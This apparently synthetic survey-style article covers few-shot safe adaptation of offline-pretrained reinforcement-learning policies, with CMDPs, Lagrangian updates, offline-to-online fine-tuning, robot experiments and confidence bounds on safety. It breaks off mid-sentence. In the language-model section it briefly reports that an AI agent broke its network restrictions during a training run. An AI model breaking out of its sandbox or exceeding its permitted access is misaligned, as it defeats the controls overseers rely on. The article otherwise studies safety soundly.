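# Few-shot safe adaptation of offline-pretrained policies to new environments

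## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps its observations to its next action. The policy is usually a neural network. Few-shot safe adaptation takes a policy already trained on a fixed set of recorded data and adjusts it for an environment the data do not cover. Only a handful of trials are available for the adjustment, and these must stay within safety limits because a real machine may be carrying them out near people.

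Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, taught a Franka arm (a research robot with seven joints) to reach a target on a table without touching the obstacles in between. A person first steered the arm through 200 movements of 80 time steps each. The arm reached the target without hitting an obstacle in 120 of them and missed the target without hitting anything in 30. It hit an obstacle in the other 50, though 40 of those still ended at the target. The researchers trained a policy on these logs and then changed the layout, using obstacles of another shape, more obstacles, or a target of another shape. Before any adjustment, the arm collided with something in at least half of the test runs on each new layout. The problem is how to retrain the policy on a new layout while avoiding collisions during the retraining.

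### Reward, cost and the limit on cost

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state after an action (the dynamics), a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one run from start to finish, which for the arm is one 80-step movement. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events in the environment and in the policy's own choices.

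Many methods also train a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward that follows an action. Its output, Q(s, a) for action a in state s, should satisfy a consistency condition:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average. The value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Training reduces the difference between the two sides, and the policy then shifts towards actions with high Q. The right-hand side contains another of the critic's estimates, which will matter later.

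Nothing so far treats a collision as special. A designer could subtract points for one, but would have to decide how many, and a policy might still "buy" collisions if the reward were large enough. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two things apart by adding a cost beside the reward. In the logs of Cao and colleagues the reward is 1 when the arm reaches the target. The cost is 1 at every time step from the moment the arm touches an obstacle until the obstacle stops moving, and 0 otherwise, so a light tap costs little and a long shove costs a lot. Write R(π) for the expected return of policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost per episode, and c for the cost limit. The problem is then:

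maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ c

A policy is feasible if it keeps within the limit. Feasibility depends on both the policy and the environment, so the same arm policy can be feasible among the old obstacles and infeasible among new ones. Methods for this problem often train a cost critic, which estimates future cost the way an ordinary critic estimates future reward. Some instead train a safety critic, which estimates the (discounted) probability that the agent will later break a constraint.

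### A price on cost

A neural network learns by nudging its weights to raise or lower a single number, and the CMDP has two numbers and an inequality. The commonest way round this is Lagrangian relaxation, which folds the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ · (C(π) − c)

This can replace the original problem because a policy that breaks the limit can never be optimal. Its bracket is positive, so a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low. For a policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the worst λ is zero and only the return remains. This form is also convenient in practice. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values, provided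 both use the same discount. For any fixed λ, the problem is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with "reward minus λ times cost" as the reward, and existing algorithms apply almost unchanged.

That leaves the choice of λ. Algorithms alternate between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ by the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (C(π) − c))

The step size α sets how fast λ moves. As an invented example, suppose the arm is allowed an average of one time step of contact per episode, and α is 0.5. A policy that averages five steps of contact raises λ by 2. If the next policy averages 0.2, λ drops by 0.4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises when cost is over budget and can fall again once the policy is safely conservative. The maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, because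 a negative λ would make the training objective reward the arm for collisions.

This method reacts late to changes in cost, which matters directly for adaptation. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) observes that the dual update is a form of integral control, because λ is a running total of past excesses over the cost limit. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, and it stays high for some time after the cost has come down. The policy therefore swings between too risky and too cautious, violating the limit along the way. The paper damps these swings by adding one term that responds to the present excess and another that responds to its rate of change.

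Even a well-damped update depends on an estimate of C(π) from episodes the algorithm has already run. If λ starts too low for the new environment, it rises only after the measured cost exceeds the limit, which for the arm means after collisions. These limitations don't matter much over thousands of episodes, because λ has time to settle, but ten episodes may be too few.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

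Offline reinforcement learning usually means learning from a static dataset without interacting with the environment. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the dataset as a collection of transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The actions come from a behaviour policy, which is whoever or whatever was in control during the recording (for the arm, a person with a hand controller). Datasets for safe offline reinforcement learning also record the cost. Offline pretraining is training on a static dataset, online fine-tuning is further training on data that the policy collects by acting, and offline-to-online reinforcement learning is offline pretraining followed by online fine-tuning.

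The central difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters. It arises even when the environment does not change. To improve on the recordings, a policy must act differently from the person who was recorded, and this will lead it to states that person never visited.

Levine and colleagues illustrate the damage with a result from imitation learning. Suppose a network learns from recorded states labeled with the best action, and has an error rate of ε on states like those. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner could instead run its own policy and get correct labels for the states it reached, the bound would grow only with Hε. For an 80-step arm movement and an error rate of 1%, the two bounds are 64 mistakes and 0.8, ignoring constant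 factors. These are worst cases, and real policies often do better. Mistakes can build up this way because one slip takes the arm to an unfamiliar pose, where the 1% error rate no longer holds, and further slips follow until the episode ends.

Training with a critic adds a second problem, which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls extrapolation error. Under the consistency condition for Q, the value of a recorded action depends on the value of a′, the action the current policy would take in the next state. If the dataset contains nothing like a′ in that state, the network still outputs a value for it, but there is no recorded outcome to correct that value. Some of these estimates will be too high and others too low. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates, so it favours the overestimated ones. Their inflated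 values feed into the estimates for earlier states, which spreads the error.

An agent that can act corrects this error when it tries the overrated action, gets a worse outcome than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains. Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents at the same time with the same algorithm and the same stream of data, but only one of them acted in the simulation. The passive agent did markedly worse in every trial. In another test, they gave the learner a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The researchers' remedy was to keep the policy close to actions that appear in the data, and much later work in offline learning is a variation on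 that idea.

The same reasoning applies to a cost critic, with the sign reversed. A policy that seeks low estimated cost will favour actions whose danger the critic underestimates. For the arm, these are likely to be in regions where the logs contain little data, for instance the space where a new obstacle now stands.

The word "offline" is used in two senses. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual one, in which the dataset is offline because the agent has it before any online evaluation in the environment. Other work, including some of the theory of safe adaptation, counts everything before deployment as offline, which can include as much practice in a simulator as the designers choose. Wachi and colleagues nearly merge the two senses when they call safe offline learning promising "if enough data or high-fidelity simulation is available". Levine and colleagues keep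 them apart. They treat training in simulation followed by transfer to the real world as a separate approach, and attribute its popularity to the shortcomings of offline methods.

A learner with a simulator can repeatedly try an action it has overrated and discover the error, and it can practise on a thousand obstacle layouts before it meets a new one. A learner with only 200 recorded movements can do neither. A guarantee that assumes a simulator therefore does not apply to a learner that has only logs.

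### What can change

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a policy trained offline may need to adapt. The data may have covered the environment incompletely, or the environment may have changed since the data was collected. Incomplete logs are still accurate, but a change in the environment may make them wrong. For example, a movement that crossed the table safely last month may now hit an obstacle.

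The distinction between the two is less sharp than it looks. The arm's policy receives camera images, so a new obstacle appears in its input. One could say that the environment was always "tables with things on them" and that the logs covered it poorly. Either way, the policy must handle something it was not trained on, but how much of the old data remains usable depends on which part of the decision problem has changed.

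If only the cost limit c changes, all the logged data remain accurate, because the arm moves as before and a collision has the same cost. But a policy that averages three steps of contact per episode becomes infeasible when the limit drops from five to two. The task is then to find another trade-off between reward and cost.

A change of layout or goal alters which states earn reward or incur cost. All three transfer tasks in Cao and colleagues' work involve this kind of change. The arm's joints still respond to commands as before, so a learned model of the arm's own motion should remain accurate, but estimates of reward and cost need to be corrected.

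Changes in the dynamics are harder to identify. If the arm has a heavier gripper or a worn joint, the same command moves it a different distance. Any recorded transition may then be inaccurate, and so may the safety margins that the policy learned from the recordings. Unlike a new obstacle, which is visible before the arm moves, a worn joint may become apparent only when the arm swings wider than it should.

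Adaptation methods differ in whether they change the policy's weights. Fine-tuning changes them, and meta-learning (training on many related tasks so that a new one needs little data) can prepare the policy for fine-tuning. In-context adaptation keeps the weights fixed and gives the policy its recent history as input, from which it can infer, for example, that a robot arm has been overshooting.

### Safe on average, safe always, safe while learning

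The constraint C(π) ≤ c limits an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still far exceed c in some of them. Suppose a robot arm is allowed an average of one step of contact per episode. If it touches nothing in 95 episodes out of 100 and drags an obstacle for 20 steps in each of the other five, the average is exactly one and the policy is feasible. That may be acceptable if the obstacle is a cardboard box, but not if it is somebody's hand.

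Wachi and colleagues sort the alternatives into two groups. One constrains expected values, as the CMDP above does. The other requires the constraint to hold with probability 1, either for the total cost of an episode or at every time step. Stricter constraints usually give more safety and less reward. Limits on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state fall between the two groups. They are hard to work with directly, but the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants collisions in at most 5% of episodes can therefore limit the expected number of contact steps per episode to 0.05. This limit is overly cautious, because one long shove counts as much as many taps.

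When the limit is zero, the two groups coincide. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means no cost in any episode (strictly, with probability 1). Cao and colleagues use this in training. They argue that the softer Lagrangian constraint always leaves some chance of violation, and replace it with the requirement that the estimated future cost be zero. A learned critic makes that estimate, so the requirement is only as reliable as the critic, which learned from 200 movements among other obstacles.

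Safe exploration requires every policy used during learning, including the half-trained ones, to satisfy the constraints. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei motivate this requirement with robots that work alongside people and should never injure anyone while exploring. They propose constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, but the algorithms they tested limit expected cost, which does not rule out an injury.

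Offline training trivially satisfies safe exploration because the arm doesn't move. Cao and colleagues describe that stage as "learning to be safe rather than learning safely". Safe exploration becomes a practical constraint only when the arm begins to act, and it then matters how safety is measured. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out what happened during training. For their simulated tasks, Cao and colleagues instead report the average cost over the whole of training, which they call "cost regret". This is much closer to measuring safe exploration as defined here, but it is still a weaker requirement, because nine harmless policies and one very harmful one can have an acceptable average cost.

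### What "few" counts

A claim that a policy adapts from few samples can refer to at least three quantities: transitions (single time steps), episodes, or gradient steps (updates of the network's weights). The ratio between them is not fixed. For example, one recorded arm movement is one episode of 80 transitions, and a learner can take one gradient step on it or a thousand.

The literature uses all of these units. Cao and colleagues report 40 gradient steps of fine-tuning for the physical arm and half a million steps for their simulated transfer task. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a "step" on the learning curves is one policy update, for which the agent runs three episodes, so a curve that settles after 100 steps has used 300 episodes. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement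 Learning* (2026) uses "few-shot" to mean that the learner receives a small set of data from the new task and takes a small number of gradient steps on it. This definition does not cover who collected the data or at what risk.

Safety depends on the episodes and transitions in the new environment, because each episode adds to the risk that the arm will hit something. Gradient steps use computing time but cannot hurt anybody.

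A good pretrained policy or critic does not guarantee that adaptation will need little interaction. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound on the interaction needed. Without further conditions on the structure of the pretrained value function, adapting it can take as much interaction as learning from scratch, even when the function is already close to the optimal one.

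### The four demands together

The learner starts with a dataset from an environment M and a policy π₀ trained offline on it. A new environment M′ differs from M in its cost limit, its layout or goal, or its dynamics. The learner runs π₀ in M′, updates it to π₁, runs that, and so on up to π_N. The last policy should have a high return in M′, every policy from π₀ to π_N should keep its expected cost in M′ at or below c, and the total number of episodes should be small.

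The problem has four requirements: a policy pretrained offline, a changed environment, constraints that hold during adaptation, and few samples. Dropping any of them gives an easier and better-studied problem. Without the pretrained policy, it is ordinary safe reinforcement learning. If M′ is the same as M, the logs are still valid evidence about the safety of the behaviour they contain. If only the final policy has to satisfy the constraints, the arm may learn about the new obstacles by hitting them. With unlimited episodes, it can gradually try movements further from those it has already found harmless.

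The formal statement also requires π₀ to be feasible, even though it has not yet had an episode in M′. The Franka arm collided in at least half of its runs on the new layouts before fine-tuning began, so under any strict limit on collisions it had broken the requirement before it learned anything. No choice of π₁ to π_N can undo those collisions. The remedy has to come from outside the learning loop, as a more cautious starting policy, a looser limit for the first few episodes, or a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe.

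## Why policies are pretrained offline and then fine-tuned online

A robot that learns from scratch begins with random movements and may need thousands of attempts to find one that works. Each attempt takes time, someone usually has to reset the scene afterwards, and failures wear out the machine. Pretraining on recorded data avoids most of this. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, pretrained a robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several types of robot, which is more experience than one robot could gather by practising one task.

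For any single task, though, good logs may be scarce, and they limit what a policy can learn. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this limit the "imitation ceiling". Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, with a delay, and tends to move slowly and cautiously. A policy that copies the recordings also copies the slowness and the occasional mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning can do better than copying because it favours the recorded actions that led to higher reward. But it has to stay near the recordings to limit extrapolation error, so it is unlikely to find a technique that nobody demonstrated.

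Online practice can find strategies that are missing from the offline data. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a robot practised plugging in an Ethernet cable. The pretrained policy often approached the port, backed off, readjusted and tried again. After practice, the robot inserted the connector in one fluid motion. If the first push failed, it kept up the pressure and wiggled the connector, which no demonstration had shown. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. This ability to find new behaviour is the main argument for fine-tuning online, but it also means that the offline data contains no evidence about whether the new behaviour is safe.

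### Early methods and the initial dip

AWAC (Nair and colleagues, 2020) was an early method covering both offline pretraining and online fine-tuning. It trains the policy to copy actions from the data, with more weight on actions that have a high advantage, meaning that the critic rates them above the policy's usual behaviour in that state. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an implicit constraint, because it pulls the policy towards actions in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), also from 2020, changes the critic instead. It adds a penalty that lowers the critic's estimates for actions the policy would choose and raises them for actions in the data, which makes the policy less likely to choose overrated actions.

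Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that AWAC and CQL both had trouble once fine-tuning began. They pretrained policies with these and two other methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. All four policies reached about 0.5 on a normalised scale. With online practice, the other three then improved slowly, but the CQL policy got worse and needed a large amount of interaction to regain what it had lost.

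The cause was that CQL had pushed the critic's estimates far below the returns the policy actually earned. Performance recovered while those estimates rose to the right range. Suppose a good grasp is worth 0.8, but the conservative critic estimates it at 0.1. During fine-tuning, the robot tries a clumsy grasp worth 0.3, and the critic learns that value from the result. The critic now rates the clumsy grasp above the good one, so the policy switches to it and switches back only after the critic has corrected its estimate of the good grasp.

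Cal-QL prevents this by giving the estimates a floor. The CQL penalty contains the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's own actions, and Cal-QL replaces that with the average of

max(Q(s, a), V_μ(s))

where V_μ(s) is the expected return of a reference policy μ from state s. In practice μ is the behaviour policy, whose returns are in the logs. Once an estimate has dropped below V_μ(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing it down. If the person who demonstrated the grasps averaged 0.5, the estimate for the good grasp should stay near or above 0.5, and a clumsy grasp worth 0.3 no longer looks attractive. Cal-QL beat earlier methods on nine of 11 simulated tasks. The logs and the fine-tuning came from the same environment, however. After a change in the environment, the recorded returns may be out of reach, and a floor based on them would be too high.

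RLPD (Ball et al., 2023) skips pretraining. It starts with untrained networks, lets them act immediately, and draws half of each training batch from the logs and half from new experience. This avoids the risk of a miscalibrated pretrained critic. Nakamoto et al. object that such methods still have to run poor policies to collect data. Doing so takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it means moving a real arm with a poor policy.

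### Practice on physical robots

RL-100 trains a robot policy in three stages. Lei and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and cardboard boxes, and loading a juicer. The first stage trains the policy to imitate human demonstrations. In the second, the robot runs the current policy, and the researchers add the new episodes to the dataset and retrain before the next round. They call this stage "iterative offline" because training happens between rounds of data collection. But the robot is acting under a learned policy, so by the definitions above this is already online fine-tuning, with the same risk of accidents. A shorter third stage updates the policy on its own latest experience. Both later stages use an objective that limits how far one update can shift the policy.

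The better of two imitation policies succeeded in 67.8% of test runs on average. The second stage raised this to 91.8% and the third to 100%. Box folding improved most in the second stage, from 48% to 96%. The final policies completed all 1,000 test runs, but most tasks had only 50 runs per policy, too few to rule out a failure rate of a few percent. Demonstrations for all eight tasks took 12.5 hours, while practice took about 85 hours and 7,002 episodes, or roughly 875 episodes per task.

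Lei and colleagues also changed three of the tasks and gave the robot one to three more hours of training on each, which they call few-shot adaptation. At the average pace of the third stage, that much continuous practice would be about 75 to 230 episodes. The robot then succeeded in every test run with a different towel and with an inverted arrangement of bowling pins, but in only 60% of runs when it had to pour into a new container. The size of the gain is unclear because the results table doesn't give success rates on the changed tasks before the extra training. On most of the tasks, an episode that an operator stopped for safety earned the same zero reward as one that ran out of time, so the learner couldn't use the reward to tell a dangerous attempt from a slow one.

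Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has reported two ways of doing this with vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. In one, Amin and colleagues retrain the whole model. They train a separate value network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, then label an action positive if it lowers this estimate by more than a set threshold, and negative otherwise. The VLA trains on all the data with the label as part of its input, and always receives the positive label when it controls the robot. It can therefore learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

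Practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. It also roughly halved the failure rate. For assembling boxes, the robots made 960 attempts in each of two rounds, 360 of them with an expert who could take over. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second. The success rate rose in both rounds, so the first update must have made the robot slower.

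Xu and colleagues leave the large model frozen and train a small policy to edit its proposals. With a as the edited sequence of actions, ã as the large model's proposal and x as the current situation, the small policy minimises

−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

The first term rewards actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the proposal. After 400 to 1,000 episodes per task (15 minutes to five hours of robot data), the robot completed the hardest part of each of four precision tasks up to three times as fast. On a difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. In tests on the Ethernet task that removed one component at a time, setting β to zero did the most harm. A variant whose small policy did not receive ã as an input eventually performed as well as the full method but failed more often during training.

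A company made these measurements on its own systems, with people on hand to take over, reset the scene and judge success. They still show that efficient practice on a physical robot currently takes several hundred to nearly two thousand episodes for one task. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 survey, advises developers to use reinforcement learning from deployment only when they can run many autonomous trials safely. That condition excludes the settings where few-shot safe adaptation would be most useful.

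### What to hold on to during fine-tuning

Besides a miscalibrated critic, forgetting can cause an early decline. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so an update that improves its behaviour in one situation can worsen it in another that the new data don't contain. Amin and colleagues guard against this by starting each round from the original pretrained model and retraining on all the task data collected so far, because repeatedly updating the latest model can cause it to drift.

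Other methods keep the pretrained policy, the dataset or both, and results have been inconsistent. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the average returns of the pretrained policy and the dataset, then staying close to whichever has the higher return. To stay close to the policy, the learner can let it collect 5,000 steps of new data before the first update, or keep the conservative penalty from pretraining. To stay close to the dataset, the learner can draw half of every training batch from it.

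Simulation tests of the rule covered 21 combinations of task and dataset, each with three pretraining methods, for a total of 63 settings. In each setting, the tests used ten random seeds and compared the best method of each kind.

| Higher return before fine-tuning | Staying close to the policy won | No significant difference | Staying close to the dataset won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
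| About equal (8 settings) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset (23 settings) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in three. It did poorly where the two returns were about equal, but the differences there were mostly small. The critics' errors suggest why the dataset matters when the policy is weaker than the dataset. In a representative case, the critic trained without the logged data, and its error on that data passed 1,000 within 100,000 steps while its value estimates diverged. Where the policy was stronger, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge.

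Li, Ni and colleagues also measure how far returns fall during fine-tuning. They define "stability" as the lowest return of any policy during fine-tuning minus the pretrained policy's return or the dataset's average return, whichever is higher, with a maximum of zero. "Plasticity" is the gap between the best and worst returns. If a policy starts at 0.6, drops to 0.2 and climbs to 0.9, and the dataset averages less than 0.6, stability is −0.4 and plasticity is 0.7. Adding both to the starting return gives the final 0.9. Safe exploration also depends on the worst policy in the sequence, but judges it by cost. The methods with the best final return can have poor stability. In 13 of the 23 settings where the dataset was stronger than the pretrained policy, the learner did better if it first reset its networks to random weights, which discards all the pretrained policy's skill before fine-tuning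 begins.

The rule is harder to apply when the environment has changed, because the average return in the logs describes the old environment. The only direct way to measure the policy's return in the new one is to run it there, which uses up some of the few available episodes.

A learner may also have to do without its logs, for reasons of storage, privacy or licensing, or because a change in the environment has made them wrong. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) studies what goes wrong in this case. In one of its algorithms, a network called the behavioural prior proposes several plausible actions for the current state, and a critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. During pretraining, the prior learns to imitate the logged actions, which is called behavioural cloning. If cloning continues after the logs are gone, the prior starts to imitate the agent's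 own recent actions. The critic chose those actions, so the prior narrows towards whatever the critic favoured early on. Later proposals come from that narrower range, and the critic has little chance to correct its estimates for other actions it had underrated.

The remedy is to freeze the prior and keep training the critic. Islam and colleagues compared freezing the prior with continuing to train it by cloning, using three algorithms on 35 tasks from seven domains of OGBench, a collection of simulated manipulation and navigation problems. Each agent had a million offline training updates and then a million steps of online interaction. Freezing improved results with all three algorithms, by varying amounts. On a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 0.85 when cloning stopped at the start of fine-tuning and 0.40 when it continued throughout. On a task in which a simulated four-legged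 robot moves a ball, the rates were 0.71 and 0.19.

The experiments also tested other explanations for the collapse. Making the cloning term ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent it. Collecting 25,000 transitions with the pretrained policy before the first update did, but freezing still led to higher success. The remedy failed with a Gaussian prior, which can represent only one preferred action in each state plus some noise around it. Each task had only three random seeds, but the gaps on the two tasks above are large. All the fine-tuning took place in the environment where the logs were recorded. If a new obstacle required a movement absent from the logs, a frozen prior might never propose it, and the critic would have no suitable action to choose.

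### How much pretraining is necessary

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining the critic can do more harm than good. Offline datasets for difficult tasks consist largely of failed or mediocre attempts. A critic trained on them for a long time spreads the low returns back to earlier states and underestimates a policy that is about to improve. They therefore pretrain only the policy, by imitation, and then train a new critic briefly on the offline data, for about 0.5% of all training steps, before the agent begins to act.

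Critic-free pretraining mostly matched or beat the usual procedure in tests with four algorithms in eight simulated domains, and one algorithm's success rate on a puzzle task rose from under 0.4 to about 0.7. On three tasks with human demonstrations, the two procedures performed mostly the same. The claim is narrower than the name suggests, since the policy is still pretrained and the new critic still learns from the logs first. But the results are evidence against long critic pretraining, and they fit the worst-case bound described earlier, under which a nearly correct value function may not reduce the interaction needed at all.

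*Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no offline data. Instead, the agent learns a prior from its own experience during training. A generative network learns to reproduce the agent's past actions, with a bias towards those that the critics rate highly. The network then proposes several actions, the critics select the best, and training moves the policy towards that action. On simulated control tasks, Gao and colleagues report higher sample efficiency and more stable learning than leading online algorithms.

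This seems to contradict Islam and colleagues, whose agents collapsed when their priors learned from their own recent behaviour. One possible reason is that an agent without pretraining has no pretrained prior to lose. Another is that Gao and colleagues' network favours high-value actions, whereas plain cloning copies every action. Gao and colleagues' result shows that experience can supply a useful prior, but outperforming other online algorithms doesn't show that pretraining is unnecessary. Their agent also has nothing to guide its first actions. For a robot near people, a competent starting policy is valuable even if it doesn't improve the final return.

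### Language-model agents

Language models are the largest instance of this pattern. Developers pretrain a model to predict what comes next in a fixed body of text, much as a robot policy learns to imitate recordings. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where the model acts, often with software tools, and is rewarded for the result. Many add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which has the same purpose as the β term that keeps Xu and colleagues' robot close to its pretrained proposals. Trial and error is much easier than in robotics because a developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel and no arm can break. Attempts can still do harm if the agent reaches systems outside its training environment. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training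 run broke its network restrictions (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

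## How much a few trials can show about safety

The Franka arm collided so often on new layouts that a few test runs were enough to reveal the problem. Rarer collisions are harder to rule out. Suppose a fine-tuned policy runs ten episodes in a new environment and nothing goes wrong. If each episode independently has probability p of containing a violation, the chance of ten clean episodes is (1 − p)^10. For p = 26%, that chance is still 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, ten clean episodes therefore rule out only violation rates above 26%. After n clean episodes, the upper bound is:

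p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes n independent episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n once n passes 30 or so. The bound is 14% for 20 episodes, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. A better learning algorithm can't extract more information from the same record, because a perfectly safe policy and one that fails in a quarter of its episodes can both produce it.

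Even these figures assume that the test episodes are independent and typical of later use. Ten runs among the same obstacles on the same afternoon are weak evidence of how the policy will handle different obstacles a week later. Testing also carries risk. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% would collide three times on average in the 300 episodes needed to rule out a higher rate.

### Bounding the average cost

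A CMDP limits expected cost rather than the chance of a violation. Suppose an episode can cost anything from 0 to 100 and the cost limit is 20. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives this upper bound at 95% confidence:

C(π) ≤ Ĉ + 100 · √(ln 20 / (2n))

Ĉ is the average cost over n episodes, and the 20 inside the logarithm is 1/0.05 (not the cost limit). After ten episodes with no cost, the bound is about 39, almost twice the limit. The bound falls below 20 only after 38 such episodes. With a measured average cost of 10, getting below the limit takes 150 episodes, and with an average of 15 it takes 600, because halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number of episodes needed.

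Other bounds can be tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. Each episode's cost is at most 100, so a policy with an average cost of 20 must incur some cost in at least a fifth of its episodes. The chance that 14 episodes in a row have zero cost is therefore at most 0.8^14, or 4.4%, so 14 zero-cost episodes are enough where Hoeffding's inequality needs 38. This argument no longer applies if any episode has a nonzero cost. Empirical Bernstein bounds work for any set of measured costs and take into account how much those costs vary. When the costs barely vary, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, but larger constants make these bounds looser than Hoeffding's when there are few episodes.

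| Episodes, all with zero cost | Bound on violation probability | Bound on mean cost (Hoeffding) | Bound on mean cost (empirical Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39 | 96 |
| 20 | 14% | 27 | 45 |
| 60 | 5% | 16 | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 7 | 3 |

When no episode has incurred any cost, the percentages in the second column are also the best possible bounds on mean cost, at 26 after ten episodes and 14 after 20. The bound of 26 can't be lowered because a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 26% of its episodes and none in the others would still complete ten episodes without cost 5% of the time. A better inequality can therefore reduce the number of episodes needed by more than half, but ten are still too few to show that mean cost is within a limit of 20.

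### Each update starts the count again

All these figures apply to one fixed policy, but adaptation keeps changing the policy. Suppose a learner runs ten policies in turn, for ten episodes each, without a violation. If the designer had fixed all ten policies in advance, the hundred clean episodes would bound their average violation rate at about 3%. But the last policy, the one deployed, was tested for only ten episodes, so the bound on its own violation rate is still 26%.

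Safe exploration is even more demanding because it covers every policy in the sequence. If each of ten bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%. The usual remedy is to allow each bound a 0.5% chance of error, which keeps the total at or below 5%. Showing that every policy's violation rate is below 5% then takes 104 episodes without a violation per policy, or 1,040 in total, compared with 59 for a single policy.

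Choosing a policy by its record adds a further bias. If 20 candidates each fail in 26% of episodes, about one will complete ten episodes without failing by luck, and a learner that selects for a clean record will choose it.

The algorithm in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) discards its running averages of reward and cost and restarts its episode count whenever it changes the policy.

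Earlier trials retain some value when an update is small. Suppose the old and new policies are stochastic, and in any state their action choices can be matched so that they differ at most 0.1% of the time. Over an 80-step arm movement, the two policies then behave identically in at least 92% of episodes, so the new violation rate is at most 8 percentage points above the old one. This provides some safety justification for methods that limit the size of each update, such as RL-100. But the possible increase accumulates, and after ten such updates the limit is 80 percentage points, which is too loose to guarantee much about safety.

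### Learning where the danger is

The learner also has to find out which actions are dangerous, and it learns little about this from episodes that incur no cost. A cost critic trained only on such episodes can satisfy its training objective by predicting zero cost everywhere, including for states and actions that were never tried.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed the unsafe data from logs for 17 simulated tasks, mostly navigation among hazards. Policies trained on the remaining data by behavioural cloning exceeded the cost threshold on all 17 tasks. So did policies trained with FISOR, an offline method designed for constraints that allow no violations.

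The explanation is that some states are safe now but make a violation unavoidable. When an operator stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the recording contains no violation. Without the operator, the robot's momentum would have carried it into the wall. A learner that has never seen a crash can't tell the last recorded state from a harmless one.

Xue and colleagues' remedy, called PROCO, generates the missing accidents in simulation. A language model receives a written description of the safety rule and writes a cost function, with instructions to make it stricter than the rule. The learner trains a set of dynamics models on the logs, simulates a few steps from logged states with some noise added to the actions, and keeps the simulated runs that contain a violation. It then estimates the worst violation that lies ahead:

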